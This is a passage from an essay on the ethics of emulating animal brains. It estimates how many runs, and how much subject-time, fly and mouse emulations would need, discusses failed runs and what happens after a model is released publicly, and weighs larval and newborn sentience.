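CyberChild probably felt nothing either. Calling 21 simulated neurons an amygdala doesn't make them do what an amygdala does, and a program that cries when a number falls too low may be doing little more than a thermostat does. But a laboratory that used neuron counts to decide which models needed safeguards would never have examined it. It would be more sensible to ask whether a model has a body to protect, signals that stand for damage, and circuits that use those signals to learn and choose. By that test, a complete simulation of a fly or a fish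 larva would need more care than the simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which has more than 60 times as many neurons as either but no brainstem or body.

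## How many runs each stage takes

A laboratory will probably have to run a simulated fly brain tens of thousands of times, and perhaps millions, to produce one working emulation. Most runs will be short, often about a second of simulated time, so even a huge number of them may add up to little simulated time.

Nobody has emulated a fly yet, so the best way to estimate how many runs it would take is to look at how often researchers run today's simulations. Those simulations very probably feel nothing, but a team building an emulation would presumably use similar methods.

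### Searching for the missing values

Modellers use many of the runs to find the values that a wiring map leaves out. Recordings of a living brain help, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, many different sets of values often fit the same recordings, so modellers may have to try a great many sets.

The simplest way to search is a parameter sweep, which tries every combination of a few values for each unknown quantity. Suppose a fly model has six unknowns, such as the strengths of six types of synapse, and a team tries five values for each. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, settings. Testing each setting in 30 trials of one second each takes 468,750 runs, but the total subject-time is only about 130 hours, less than a week of one fly's life.

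If a sweep tries five values for each unknown, every added unknown multiplies the work by five, so sweeps soon become impossible. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 46,000 neurons with 734 unknowns. Sweeping them all together would have meant testing about 10^513 settings.

They used gradient descent instead, training each model to detect motion in film clips. After every four clips, the program calculated how the model's error would change if each unknown were slightly higher or lower, then adjusted all the unknowns at once to reduce the error. The models worked well after about 250,000 adjustments, so each one processed about a million clips. At 0.792 seconds per clip, that is nine days of subject-time.

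The team fitted 50 models in this way, all with the same wiring, which took 50 million clips and about 458 days in total. They needed more than one model because quite different values did the task almost equally well. Using many models also made the predictions more accurate. The median prediction across the models was correct for all 32 cell types on whether they respond to brightening or to dimming, while the model that was best at detecting motion was correct for 30.

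Worm modellers work with ensembles too. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, built one for the circuit that steers a worm towards salt. *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* later used a genetic algorithm to search for 23 unknown values. The algorithm starts with random sets of values, tests them all, and makes the next generation by altering and combining the better ones. The researchers used 96 sets at a time, continued for 300 generations and repeated the search 200 times. That comes to about 5.8 million runs, even though the worm has a tiny nervous system.

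### Repeats, silenced neurons and scrambled wiring

Experiments on a finished model take many more runs. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) ran their whole-brain fly model 30 times per experiment, for one second each time. They needed repeats because the model's sensory neurons fire at random moments, so each trial differs slightly.

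To find out which neurons feeding depends on, the researchers silenced 200 neurons one at a time while stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at eight different rates. If they ran each combination 30 times, this experiment alone took 48,000 runs and 13 hours of subject-time. In most of those runs, the virtual fly only tasted sugar. In an emulation, though, silencing a neuron that normally restrains others could set off a seizure, and the experimenters might not know which neurons were risky until they had silenced them.

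Shiu and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on their guesses. In two altered models they made all synapses 30 per cent stronger or weaker, and in two others they made inhibition 50 per cent stronger or weaker. They repeated 164 tests with each model, at 30 trials per test, which took nearly 20,000 more runs.

The model's behaviour depended heavily on the guess that glutamate inhibits neurons. Treating glutamate as excitatory instead stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats it as excitatory. As long as modellers disagree about whether glutamate excites or inhibits neurons, they will have to run both versions.

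The most troubling runs are those in which researchers deliberately scramble a brain. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the model's connections 100 times, and the taste of sugar activated the main feeding neuron in only one of the shuffled brains. Jin and colleagues used the fly's wiring to control a virtual body, then trained two other networks for comparison, one with the fly's connections rewired and one with random connections. On the sharpest turns, the real wiring steered the body with an average error of 8 degrees, compared with 14 for the rewired network and 125 for the random one.

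Such comparisons are good science and the obvious way to avoid being fooled by another digital sphinx. But with an emulation, they would mean producing failed runs on purpose. A scrambled brain might feel nothing, or it might be in constant distress that doesn't show in its behaviour.

### Training a virtual body

Simulating a body adds more runs, because a simulated fly has to learn to use its legs. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated fly to walk and fly by trial and error. Many copies ran at the same time on separate processors. A central program collected their results, improved the controller and sent the new version back to every copy. An attempt ended early if the fly failed, for instance by hitting the ground in a flying task, so this kind of training can begin with many very short runs.

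With newer software, a laboratory can run thousands of copies on a single graphics processor. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how many steps, or cycles of sensing and acting, several virtual animals needed to come close to their best performance. The fly took about 120 million, the rat 650 million and the worm 700 million. The fly's controller acts 500 times a second, so its 120 million steps come to about 67 hours of subject-time. A smaller brain doesn't guarantee shorter training. The worm needed the most steps even though it only had to crawl forwards, perhaps because its virtual body has 95 muscles.

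Ordinary artificial networks controlled the bodies in both projects, so no copy of a fly's brain was running while the virtual flies fell over. When a connectome is part of the controller, it runs during training too. Jin and colleagues ran the wiring of the whole fly brain throughout training, and the sphinx's makers did the same with the worm's wiring. Eon Systems linked brain and body by hand for its virtual fly, but mentions trial-and-error learning as an alternative. If a team trained an emulated fly that way, the emulation would be running during every fall. It would be safer to train the body with a stand-in network first and connect the emulation afterwards.

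### The cost of a run

Researchers can make far fewer runs of mammal-sized models because each run takes so much computing. One second of Shiu and colleagues' fly model takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. At that speed, the sweep of 468,750 runs would take 39 hours on 1,000 threads, which many universities could arrange. At the speed of the Japanese cerebellum model, the same sweep would take a supercomputer more than eight years. The simulation of the whole mouse cortex also needed a supercomputer, so researchers are unlikely to run it half a million times soon.

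At present, cost probably limits the number of mouse runs more than any ethical rule does, but it will not always do so. A mouse brain has more types of neuron than a fly brain and more unknown values to fit, so a mouse emulation might take more runs than a fly emulation if computing became cheap enough. A laboratory that starts with mice today would have to limit its runs to save money, whereas a later one might not.

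### Why time is a better measure than runs

The table sets the number of runs beside the subject-time they contain. The figures for silencing neurons assume 30 trials of each combination.

| Work | Runs | Subject-time |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing 200 neurons in the fly brain model | 48,000 | 13 hours |
| Sweep of six unknowns (the example above) | 468,750 | 130 hours |
| Fitting one model of the fly's visual system | 1 million | 9 days |
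| Fitting all 50 visual models | 50 million | 458 days |

The number of runs can be a very misleading measure of suffering. The sweep has 47 times as many runs as a laboratory that makes 10,000 fly runs of ten minutes each, but only a thirteenth of the subject-time. If the emulated flies suffered at the same rate in both, the sweep would cause a thirteenth as much suffering.

Counting steps is no better, because a step can cover different amounts of time. In Vaxenburg and colleagues' virtual fly, the controller acts every 2 milliseconds during walking and every 0.2 milliseconds during flight, so a billion steps would be 23 days of walking but just over two days of flying.

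Subject-time also makes it easier to compare animals. In the earlier example, avoiding one mouse run offset about 317 fly runs of the same length. At that ratio, the 130-hour sweep would be worth running if it spared emulated mice 25 minutes of equally bad experience. If flies and mice can suffer equally intensely, it would have to spare the mice about 41 hours.

Counting runs is still worthwhile because some harms might occur once per run, however long the run lasts. Starting a brain from an unnatural state, with every neuron silent, might produce a brief shock. Some people also think killing an animal is bad for it even if it feels no pain, and they might object to stopping an emulation for the same reason. On that view, half a million one-second runs could be worse than one run of 130 hours.

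Short runs may also contain less suffering per second. In people, a stimulus seems to take a few tenths of a second to become conscious, and hunger or dread takes much longer to build up. An emulated fly that is restarted every second has no time to become exhausted or to learn that it can't escape. Anyone who thinks that an hour of pain for one animal is worse than a second of pain for each of 3,600 animals should also give long runs extra weight. A laboratory could allow for all these views by recording the number of runs and the length of each.

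The number of living flies used in research would be a useful comparison, but there seems to be no sound estimate of it. European and British laws on animal research don't protect flies or require laboratories to count them.

To test their model, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, using ten flies for each type. They knocked the flies out with carbon dioxide, glued them to glass slides with nail polish and left them for two hours to recover before the test. At least 1,060 flies therefore spent a total of more than 2,100 hours on the slides. Simulating the same activations at three rates, with 30 trials of each, would take less than three hours of subject-time. If flies can suffer, the tests on living flies were a much greater concern than the same number of tests on an emulation would be. However, the model could not have replaced the living flies, because they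 were needed to test it.

### Whether identical runs add suffering

All these totals count identical runs separately, following Bostrom rather than Zuboff. In his 2006 paper, Bostrom also defends this way of counting by arguing that an infinite universe probably already contains a brain in exactly the same state as any brain we could create. If duplicates added nothing, torturing someone in such a universe would add no suffering, since an identical experience would exist anyway. Bostrom considers this absurd and concludes that duplicates must add something.

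On Zuboff's view, running another identical brain doesn't create another pain, just as printing another copy of a novel doesn't create another story. Bostrom's argument against this view seems stronger. A defender of Zuboff's view could reply that the universe may be too small to contain our duplicates, but it would be very odd if the wrongness of torture depended on a discovery in astronomy.

Bostrom and Shulman specify that the two runs must be independent, but they can happen on the same computer. Thousands of copies on one graphics processor would therefore count as thousands if the program calculates each one separately.

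Exact duplicate runs are rare in practice, because even repeated trials of the same experiment differ when the input is random, as it is in Shiu and colleagues' model. A programmer who needs an exact repeat could often save the activity from the first run and play it back instead. Playback doesn't recalculate how the neurons affect one another, so a functionalist would not expect it to produce any new experience.

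Near-duplicates are harder to judge. Suppose two runs in a sweep differ only because one synapse is 1 per cent stronger or a few spikes arrive a millisecond later. The calculations are different, but the experiences might be exactly alike. Someone who counts identical experiences only once would then have to count the two runs as one. If all 30 trials of each setting felt the same, the sweep would contain 15,625 distinct experiences instead of 468,750. Nobody knows how small a difference a fly could feel, so on Zuboff's view nobody could say how many of the runs count.

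This uncertainty has a limited effect on expected suffering. Someone who gives Zuboff's view a 10 per cent chance of being right should lower the total by at most 10 per cent, even if all the runs in the sweep would count as one under that view, and someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should at most halve the total. Both corrections are small compared with the 500-fold uncertainty about how intensely a fly can suffer, so it is reasonable to count every run in full.

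### After the fly map became public

The laboratory that builds a small-brain model may end up doing only a fraction of the runs. Outsiders can start using a model very quickly, as happened with the male fly's wiring map. Google announced the map on 3 September 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that four days later software engineers were training it to play *Super Mario 64* and *Doom*. Within another week, people were using it for other games, trading and controlling a robot, and had launched joke cryptocurrencies. Google's AI account, which has 2.4 million followers, posted about the public's enthusiasm. Mineault was pleased that so many people were interested in the science, and there was little reason to object, since these simulated flies almost certainly felt nothing.

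An earlier case suggests that an emulation would be hard to keep under control. When Eon announced its virtual fly in March, it did not release the code that joined the brain model to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how its author, a hobbyist with no training in neuroscience, rebuilt part of that code on a laptop in about three days. The brain model and the virtual body were already public, and the hobbyist used an AI coding tool for much of the rest.

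The hobbyist ended up with a five-second clip of a fly shuffling forwards and turning slightly left. At first the hobbyist thought the fly was choosing to approach sugar, but then discovered that the program was directly stimulating a neuron that makes flies walk. When the hobbyist tried to make the fly groom itself, its legs flailed wildly. Every five seconds of simulation took at least ten minutes to compute, and the hobbyist had to retry many times. The hobbyist then put the modified code online for others to use.

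Scientists also reuse public models. *From perception to valence*, a 2025 study of how flies come to like sweet tastes, used the same brain model with its standard 30 one-second trials, while varying the synapse strength and stimulation rate. The original team did not have to approve or know about these runs.

A laboratory can promise to make no more than 10,000 runs of a fly emulation, but once it publishes the emulation, the promise covers only its own staff. If 10,000 people each ran a published fly for an hour a day, they would produce 3.65 million hours of subject-time in a year, 28,000 times as much as the sweep. If 317 hours of fly time count as much as one hour of mouse time, and the experiences are equally bad, that would offset the benefit of avoiding about 11,500 hours of mouse time. Many of the published flies might be comfortable, but some people would make mistakes, a few might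 be cruel, and nobody would monitor their runs.

This problem is worse for small brains than for large ones, because far more people have computers that can run them. A mouse emulation that needs a supercomputer has few possible users, and the machine's operators can see what those users are doing. A fly emulation might run on any good laptop. Flies are attractive to start with because emulating them takes little computing power, but this also makes it harder to limit how many fly emulations exist.

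Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would perhaps allow limited harm to a digital animal where the same treatment of a real animal would be acceptable, but they expect such cases to be rarer, since a digital mind might often do the same job without suffering. They believe society must be able to monitor any computer capable of running such minds, including private ones, to enforce these rules. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime and forget everything else it saw.

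For emulated flies, this would mean inspecting almost everyone's laptop, which seems far out of proportion to the risk. Acting before publication would be easier. A laboratory could keep the emulation on its own servers and let outsiders submit experiments, with limits on the number and length of their runs. Other scientists could still test the model independently, which they need to do to catch another sphinx.

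Publishing the wiring map but keeping the fitted values secret would be a worse compromise, because each outside team would have to search for the values itself and might repeat the hundreds of thousands of runs the first laboratory had already made.

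## Whether methods debugged on small brains spare mammals failed runs

A team searching for a model's missing values would produce many failed runs, meaning runs of a defective emulation. If researchers could make most of their mistakes on flies and fish, they might produce far fewer failed runs of mice. This is the best reason for starting with small brains, but it holds only if fly and mouse emulations go wrong in similar ways.

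### What a failed run might feel like

Seizures are probably the easiest defect to cause by accident. Suppose each spike in a network triggers, on average, m more spikes a few milliseconds later. After n steps, one spike has turned into mⁿ spikes. After 50 steps, which might take only a quarter of a second, activity has almost died out if m is 0.9 and has grown 117-fold if m is 1.1. Real brains avoid both outcomes by continually balancing excitation and inhibition, but an emulation with slightly wrong synapses might not.

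A seizure that spread through the whole brain might feel like nothing, since people usually lose consciousness during one, but a seizure confined to one part can leave a person awake and suddenly terrified.

Missing senses could be unpleasant in other ways. An emulated mouse without a body would get no signals from its skin, muscles or gut. It might feel numb, or it might feel pain, as people who lose a limb often do in the missing part. Mammals have neurons that monitor carbon dioxide in the blood. If a modeller set the input to these neurons wrongly, the mouse could feel suffocated for the whole run.

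A faulty emulation could be in constant pain. In humans, some mutations in the gene for one sodium channel make pain neurons fire too easily and cause attacks of burning pain, while other mutations in the same gene eliminate pain. A mouse emulation would contain many values like those that describe this channel. Even if they were all correct, an emulation that left out the brain's own painkilling chemicals might feel more pain than the animal ever did.

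*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) discusses defects in human emulations, some of which could also affect emulated animals. A computer calculates a brain's activity in small time steps, and if the steps are too large, neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't. Tracing software can miss synapses, which might erase memories. The paper also suggests that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

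### Sandberg and Metzinger on engineering errors

Researchers might not notice that a defective emulation was suffering. Chomanski attributes this worry to Metzinger, Basl and the philosopher Sander Beckers. Engineers could cause suffering by mistake, and if they couldn't tell whether their creation was conscious, they wouldn't know to stop.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) sets four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be able to enter states that it wants to end. It must also experience those states as real and as its own, with no way to step back from them. He thinks a suffering creature can't step back from the sense that it is losing control and falling apart.

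If he is right, the crudest failures may be harmless, because a brain too scrambled to form a coherent model of itself couldn't suffer. An almost correct mouse emulation that couldn't control its legs might still suffer, so the worst failed runs might come late in a project, after the team had fixed the obvious faults. Metzinger admits that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, and anyone who thinks that raw pain needs no self-model has reason to worry about the crude failures too.

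Metzinger wants a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Starting with small animals would not avoid the ban, because a team that believed its emulated flies might be conscious would be knowingly taking that risk. He also warns that research meant to prevent artificial suffering could be the first to create it. Emulating flies in order to spare mice could have this result. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error. But a laboratory that rejects the ban still has to decide what to do about failed runs.

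Sandberg would let the research continue and care for the emulations it produces. Besides suggesting virtual painkillers, he told Live Science that researchers might not be allowed to switch off a brain-damaged human emulation, and that it was unclear whether they could store it while they tried to make a better one. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, he added that some emulations might have lives not worth experiencing and be unable to say what they wanted. This approach suits a single damaged person better than a parameter sweep. Nobody could care for hundreds of thousands of defective flies, and if an emulated mouse is having a seizure, the kindest thing is surely to stop the run.

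### Making the map

Much of the work of imaging tissue, tracing neurons and correcting the tracing carries over between species, though not always from small animals to large ones. Proofreaders used the same online editing system, CAVE, for the fly's brain and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell tissue until a light microscope can distinguish its synapses, while preserving labels that identify molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this already works well enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. It is harder in worms, because their tough outer layer often keeps the labels out. Solving this problem would teach researchers little about mice, because mice can be dissected before labelling.

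The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen roughly 165-fold since the worm was mapped, and better software accounts for much of that fall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing programs have reduced important kinds of error at least tenfold, and that proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

Time saved on one species doesn't fully carry over to another. Proofreading a mouse neuron can still take more than 120 times as long as proofreading a fly neuron. A mouse's brain also has 10,000 times the volume of a fly's, so a team has far more tissue to cut without losing or tearing a slice.

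Mapping happens after the animal is dead and before anyone runs a model. A better map prevents some failed runs, since missing synapses can upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. But most of what researchers have learned about mapping saves money and labour. Those savings could even increase the number of failed mouse runs by making a mouse project affordable sooner.

### From a map to a running model

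The next step is to work out how each cell behaves. Small animals could help most here, because modellers can practise inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure in them before having to do so in mice. A 2025 essay in Asterisk makes this case for the worm. Its author wants to record thousands of worms and use a program that searches for equations to find the properties of every neuron and connection. This would produce a method for simulating larger brains.

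General principles discovered in simple animals have held in mammals before. Boyden and Körding point to research on the sea slug *Aplysia* and on a small cluster of neurons that controls the crab's stomach. That research showed how enzymes called kinases adjust the strength of synapses, and how circuits keep their activity stable when conditions change.

The second finding could prevent some failed runs. If emulated neurons weakened their inputs whenever they fired too much, the emulation might correct some of its own errors before they caused a seizure. But this adjustment can take hours or days in living tissue, so modellers would have to speed it up or accept a long and possibly unpleasant settling-in period.

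The worm is a poor guide to the details. Most of its neurons seem to signal through voltages that rise and fall gradually rather than through ordinary spikes. Its motor neurons apparently lack the sodium channels that produce spikes in other animals. It also relies heavily on chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. The receiving side of its synapses has about half as many proteins as in mammals, so a rule learned only from worms would not cover many of the proteins in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues list the difficulty of extrapolating from the worm among its main disadvantages, and Boyden and Körding say that researchers must test ideas from the worm in other species.

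Flies are closer to mice than worms are in some ways, since many fly neurons spike, and fish are closer still. A team that went from worm to fly to mouse would therefore probably learn less about mice than one that replaced the worm with a zebrafish larva.

Modellers then fit the remaining values and give the brain a body. The software for both jobs carries over fairly well. Gradient descent works on any model whose equations are smooth enough, and Zhang and colleagues used the same system to train virtual worms, flies and rats to move, though each body still needed its own training. A team that had only simulated flies would also have had no practice simulating a mouse's lungs, warm blood or mammalian hormones.

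Modellers have reused each other's work most easily within a species. BAAIWorm took its cell shapes, its synapse models and the basis of its body from OpenWorm. But adapting OpenWorm's software to other animals is still on Zanichelli and colleagues' list of projects that someone might fund.

### Why fitted values stay with their species

A method for finding a parameter's value may work in any animal, but the value itself usually won't. Neurons in the mapped piece of mouse cortex have about 11 times as many synapses as those in Shiu's fly model. If a modeller gave mouse synapses the same strength as the fly's and the neurons fired at the same rates, each mouse neuron would receive about 11 times as much input as a fly neuron. The model might have a seizure or fall silent, depending on whether excitation or inhibition was stronger.

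Dividing the value by 11 would not solve the problem, because a fitted value also makes up for whatever the model leaves out. If Shiu's model lacks electrical connections that help drive the motor neuron used for fitting, the fitting will have compensated by making the synapses too strong. A mouse model would leave out different things and need a different correction.

Firing rates can differ greatly even within one animal. In young zebrafish, some motor neurons fire 40 to 50 spikes a second in bursts, certain neurons in the cerebellum fire about nine a second, and some neurons involved in balance barely fire at rest. A single threshold fitted to the first group would be wrong for the others.

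Learning makes mammals even harder to emulate. The wiring of one fly is much like that of another, at least where the connections are strong, so a team can combine a map from one fly with recordings from others. Experience shapes far more of the mammalian cortex than of the fly brain. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most neurons in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye. Two mice with different histories may therefore need different parameter values, and a team that pooled data from many mice, as it had with flies, might produce an emulation that matches no real mouse.

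This shouldn't be exaggerated, because a network that Wang and colleagues trained on some mice needed only partial retraining to predict the activity of neurons in another mouse. Training an invertebrate before scanning it, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, would also give modellers practice with learned connections, though on a much smaller scale than in the cortex.

Habits learned on flies could also do harm. Treating glutamate as inhibitory, for example, is a good working assumption for flies but would ruin an emulation of a mouse. That difference is too well known to overlook, but a team might not notice a subtler one until the emulated mouse was already running.

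### Testing an emulation

A laboratory can't count its failed runs unless it can recognise a failure, and the field has no standard test. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations to predict neural activity, behave correctly in a body and respond correctly when someone interferes with them. The Asterisk essay says a simulated worm on a simulated plate should do what a real worm would do, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift further from the real worm over time.

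Tests that interfere with the brain are the most convincing, because a model can reproduce ordinary behaviour through the wrong mechanism, as the digital sphinx did. Boyden and Körding suggest removing an ion channel from the model and comparing the result with a gene-edited worm that lacks the same channel. If both change in the same way, the model has probably captured something about the cause of the behaviour.

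Linssen and Koene, of Carboncopies, propose two sets of tests for human emulations. The first measures the network's activity, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and how closely the neurons synchronise. The second tests the person's memory, planning, movement and language. They concede that nobody knows which tests are necessary or what score should count as a pass. Researchers could use most of the first set on any animal with spiking neurons, but would have to replace much of the second for mice.

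These tests measure how closely an emulation resembles the original, not its wellbeing. Linssen and Koene point out that a faithful emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a mouse with a painful injury would pass every test while in pain.

The most thorough check would compare every neuron in the emulation with a recording of the same neuron in the animal. No complete set of such recordings exists for any species. The microscopes that cover most of a small brain typically take only 1 to 30 images a second, and faster methods cover fewer cells or work for only a short time.

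In the mouse, the main obstacle is depth. Light penetrates only about 750 microns into tissue, according to the Asterisk essay, so microscopes can't image most of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the cortex, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Electrodes reach deeper but record at most a few thousand cells. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which matter greatly for pain and fear, are therefore among the hardest parts of a mouse emulation to check.

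Experience with small animals would help here. A team could test models of the fish larva against recordings it had held back, and so learn how often a model that matches 1 per cent of the neurons is badly wrong about the rest. It could also learn to check a few milliseconds of activity for signs of a seizure before connecting a body or starting a longer run.

### How large a reduction to assume

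Nobody has measured how many failed mouse runs a fly or fish project would prevent, because nobody has completed an emulation of either animal. Even emulating the worm has taken far longer than expected. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate one at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem remained open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem is still open.

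The best available approach is to divide the failures by cause and guess how many of each kind earlier work would prevent. All the percentages below are guesses.

| Cause of failed mouse runs | Share of failures | Proportion that fly and fish work prevents | Reduction in all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software, badly chosen timesteps and poor testing | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Errors in the body and its signals to the brain | 20% | 20% | 4% |
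| Wrong rules for inferring how a cell behaves | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Wrong values for mouse neurons and learned connections | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The third row is the most important unknown. If rules learned in fish worked well in mammals and prevented 70 per cent of these failures, the total would rise to 35 per cent. The first row may overstate the benefit of emulating small animals first. Engineers could find many of the same faults by testing their software on isolated pieces of cortex, or on artificial networks whose correct values they already know, neither of which is likely to suffer. If they would do this anyway, the total would fall to 10 per cent.

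A 10 to 35 per cent reduction in failed runs therefore seems a reasonable assumption, though a cautious planner should also check what happens if there is no reduction. Assuming that work on small animals would prevent most failed runs in mice goes well beyond the evidence.

Preventing failed runs might not reduce the total number of mouse runs. If computing costs limit how many runs a laboratory can afford, it may use the computing time it saves for more experiments. The emulated mice would still benefit if those experiments caused less suffering than the failed runs they replaced. But if Metzinger is right that suffering requires a self-model, methods debugged on small animals may prevent only the crude failures, which matter least, and not those in which the emulated mouse is almost correct.

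Stopping failed runs early could reduce their total duration more than preventing some of them would. Suppose a laboratory would otherwise make 1,000 failed mouse runs of ten seconds each, or 10,000 seconds in total. Preventing a fifth of them would leave 8,000 seconds. If a program instead detected half of the failures and stopped them after half a second, 5,250 seconds would remain. Engineers could develop much of that program on pieces of cortex, without emulating a fly first. It would detect seizures easily, but it could miss a mouse in constant pain whose neurons were firing at normal rates.

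## Emulating larvae and young animals before adults

A laboratory could also emulate young animals before adults of the same species, starting with a fly larva or a newborn mouse. Neuroscientists already rely heavily on young animals, such as zebrafish larvae, mostly because small, immature brains are easier to image and record. Flies are a better test of whether starting with young animals reduces suffering, because researchers have mapped the brains of both larval and adult flies.

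### Two maps of the fly

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, traced 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses in a larva that had not yet moulted. The adult brain has 139,255 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. That is about 46 times as many neurons and 91 times as many synapses.

Winding's team chose a larva because its brain was small enough to trace in a reasonable time, yet a larva can already form short-term and long-term memories and choose between actions according to their value. Its body is transparent, so researchers can record from its neurons while it crawls. The team found that most of the brain's hubs, which are its most heavily connected neurons, connect directly with the learning centre. Some of these hubs combine what the larva has learned about a stimulus with its inborn reaction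 to it.

The neuron counts probably exaggerate the difference between the two brains. More than half of the adult's neurons are in its optic lobes, which process vision. In the black soldier fly, the brain grows from about 20,000 cells in the last larval stage to 330,000 in the adult, but 87 per cent of the adult's cells are in the optic lobes. Without those, the adult's brain has only about twice as many cells as the larva's.

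### How larvae respond to harm

Parasitic wasps inject their eggs into fly larvae, and by one estimate they succeed with more than 60 per cent of larvae in the wild. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* describes how a larva defends itself by bending sharply, rolling sideways and then crawling away fast.

*Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023) reviews what triggers this response. A probe heated to between 42°C and 52°C makes a larva roll at once, while a slightly cooler one makes it roll after a delay. The response also depends on where the harm occurs. A larva poked in the middle of the body tends to roll, but one poked on the head freezes and backs away, and one poked on the tail crawls forwards.

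The circuit begins with sensory neurons whose branches cover the whole body wall. In the nerve cord, they excite several kinds of neuron, including a group called the Basins. The Basins also receive signals about vibration, so a larva is more likely to roll if vibration accompanies the injury. One route from the Basins runs through the nerve cord to a pair of neurons called Goro, which trigger rolling when they fire. Another goes up to the brain and back. He, Borjon and Tracey (2026) found in *The motor pattern of rolling escape locomotion in Drosophila larvae* that only 11 of the 30 muscles on each side of a segment contract reliably during a roll, in a sequence completely different from that of crawling.

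Rolling by itself is poor evidence of pain, because larvae roll whenever the right neurons are excited, no matter what excites them. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* describes an experiment in which Korean researchers gave flies the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. Capsaicin had no effect on ordinary larvae but made the altered ones curl and roll. The experiment shows that the nociceptors control the response, but the response could still be a reflex.

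Larvae can also adjust their sensitivity. Those raised on food containing harmful chemicals roll less when their nociceptors fire, because serotonin weakens the signal on its way into the nerve cord. Ultraviolet damage makes them more sensitive, partly through a chemical related to substance P, which lowers the pain threshold in mammals.

An emulation of the 3,016 mapped neurons couldn't reproduce the escape, because the Basin and Goro neurons are in the nerve cord, which the map leaves out. Winding's team has images of the whole nervous system, so modellers could add the missing part. *Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva* puts the total number of neurons in the nervous system at about 10,000, and Boivin and colleagues put it at 15,000.

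### Why young insects score lower

Adult flies met six of the eight criteria for pain in the review by Gibbons and colleagues, but juvenile flies met only three or four. Meeting three or four is still substantial evidence of pain by the review's standards.

The lower score mostly reflects a lack of tests. No insect clearly failed a criterion at any age, and Barrett and colleagues say that the research gaps are especially large for juveniles. Larvae sometimes do well where researchers have studied them. Crump and colleagues say that a caterpillar, the tobacco hornworm, appears to tend the exact spot where a leg is injured, which is a good example of wound tending in insects. Winding's map, published after the review, may also strengthen the case because it shows signals from different senses converging throughout the larval brain.

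There are still reasons to think larvae are less likely to be sentient than adults. The main argument for insect sentience depends on the central complex, and Birch notes that even in the last larval stage a fruit fly has only an immature version, which develops greatly during metamorphosis. The larva that Winding's team mapped was two moults younger. Very young larvae also roll less in response to heat than older ones do. But a hard poke or direct stimulation of the Basins still makes them roll, so they may just be less sensitive to heat.

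Birch classes insect larvae as investigation priorities. He thinks an adult is more likely to be sentient than a larva, and an old larva more likely than a young one. But he warns against deliberately leaving such animals unstudied because the answer might be inconvenient. He directs this warning at insect farmers, who he thinks should pay for the research. The warning applies equally to a laboratory that chooses larvae because of their low scores.

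Even if larvae are less likely to be sentient, emulating them first may not reduce suffering. Suppose a larva has a 15 per cent chance of being sentient, half the adult's 30 per cent in the earlier examples, and can suffer just as intensely. Avoiding one adult run would then offset the expected suffering of only two larva runs of the same length. Weighting the capacity to suffer by neuron count would raise that figure to about 92, but many of the adult's extra neurons only process vision.

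Birch also points out that farmers who killed insects younger might cause more suffering, because they would need more insects to produce the same amount of protein. Similarly, a laboratory might run an emulated larva far more often than an emulated adult.

### When young mammals become sentient

Some biologists think that newborn mice and rats can't feel anything yet, which would make them very attractive to emulate. Mellor and Diesch (2006), in *Onset of sentience*, argued that an animal can suffer only if it is conscious and its brain can turn sensory signals into sensations. Mellor, Diesch and Johnson (2010), in *When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient?*, concluded that no mammal studied so far is conscious before birth.

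The biologists give different reasons for different species. Lambs and calves are born with mature brains, which could support consciousness before birth, but low oxygen and chemicals such as adenosine keep them asleep in the womb. Mice, rats, kittens and rabbits are born with brains too immature for consciousness. The evidence comes mainly from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. At first the EEG is flat. Short bursts of activity then appear and lengthen until the activity is continuous. Later the EEG shows two distinct kinds of sleep, and finally sleep alternates with waking. The biologists argue that consciousness can't begin before the two kinds of sleep become distinct, which happens about 10 to 12 days after birth in rats and mice.

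| Age of rat pup | EEG | Behaviour | EEG response to a tail clamp, under anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 days | Bursts, becoming continuous | Huddles, suckles and crawls | None |
| 12 to 14 days | Kinds of sleep separating, waking cycles beginning | Explores; eyes open at about 14 days | Slight |
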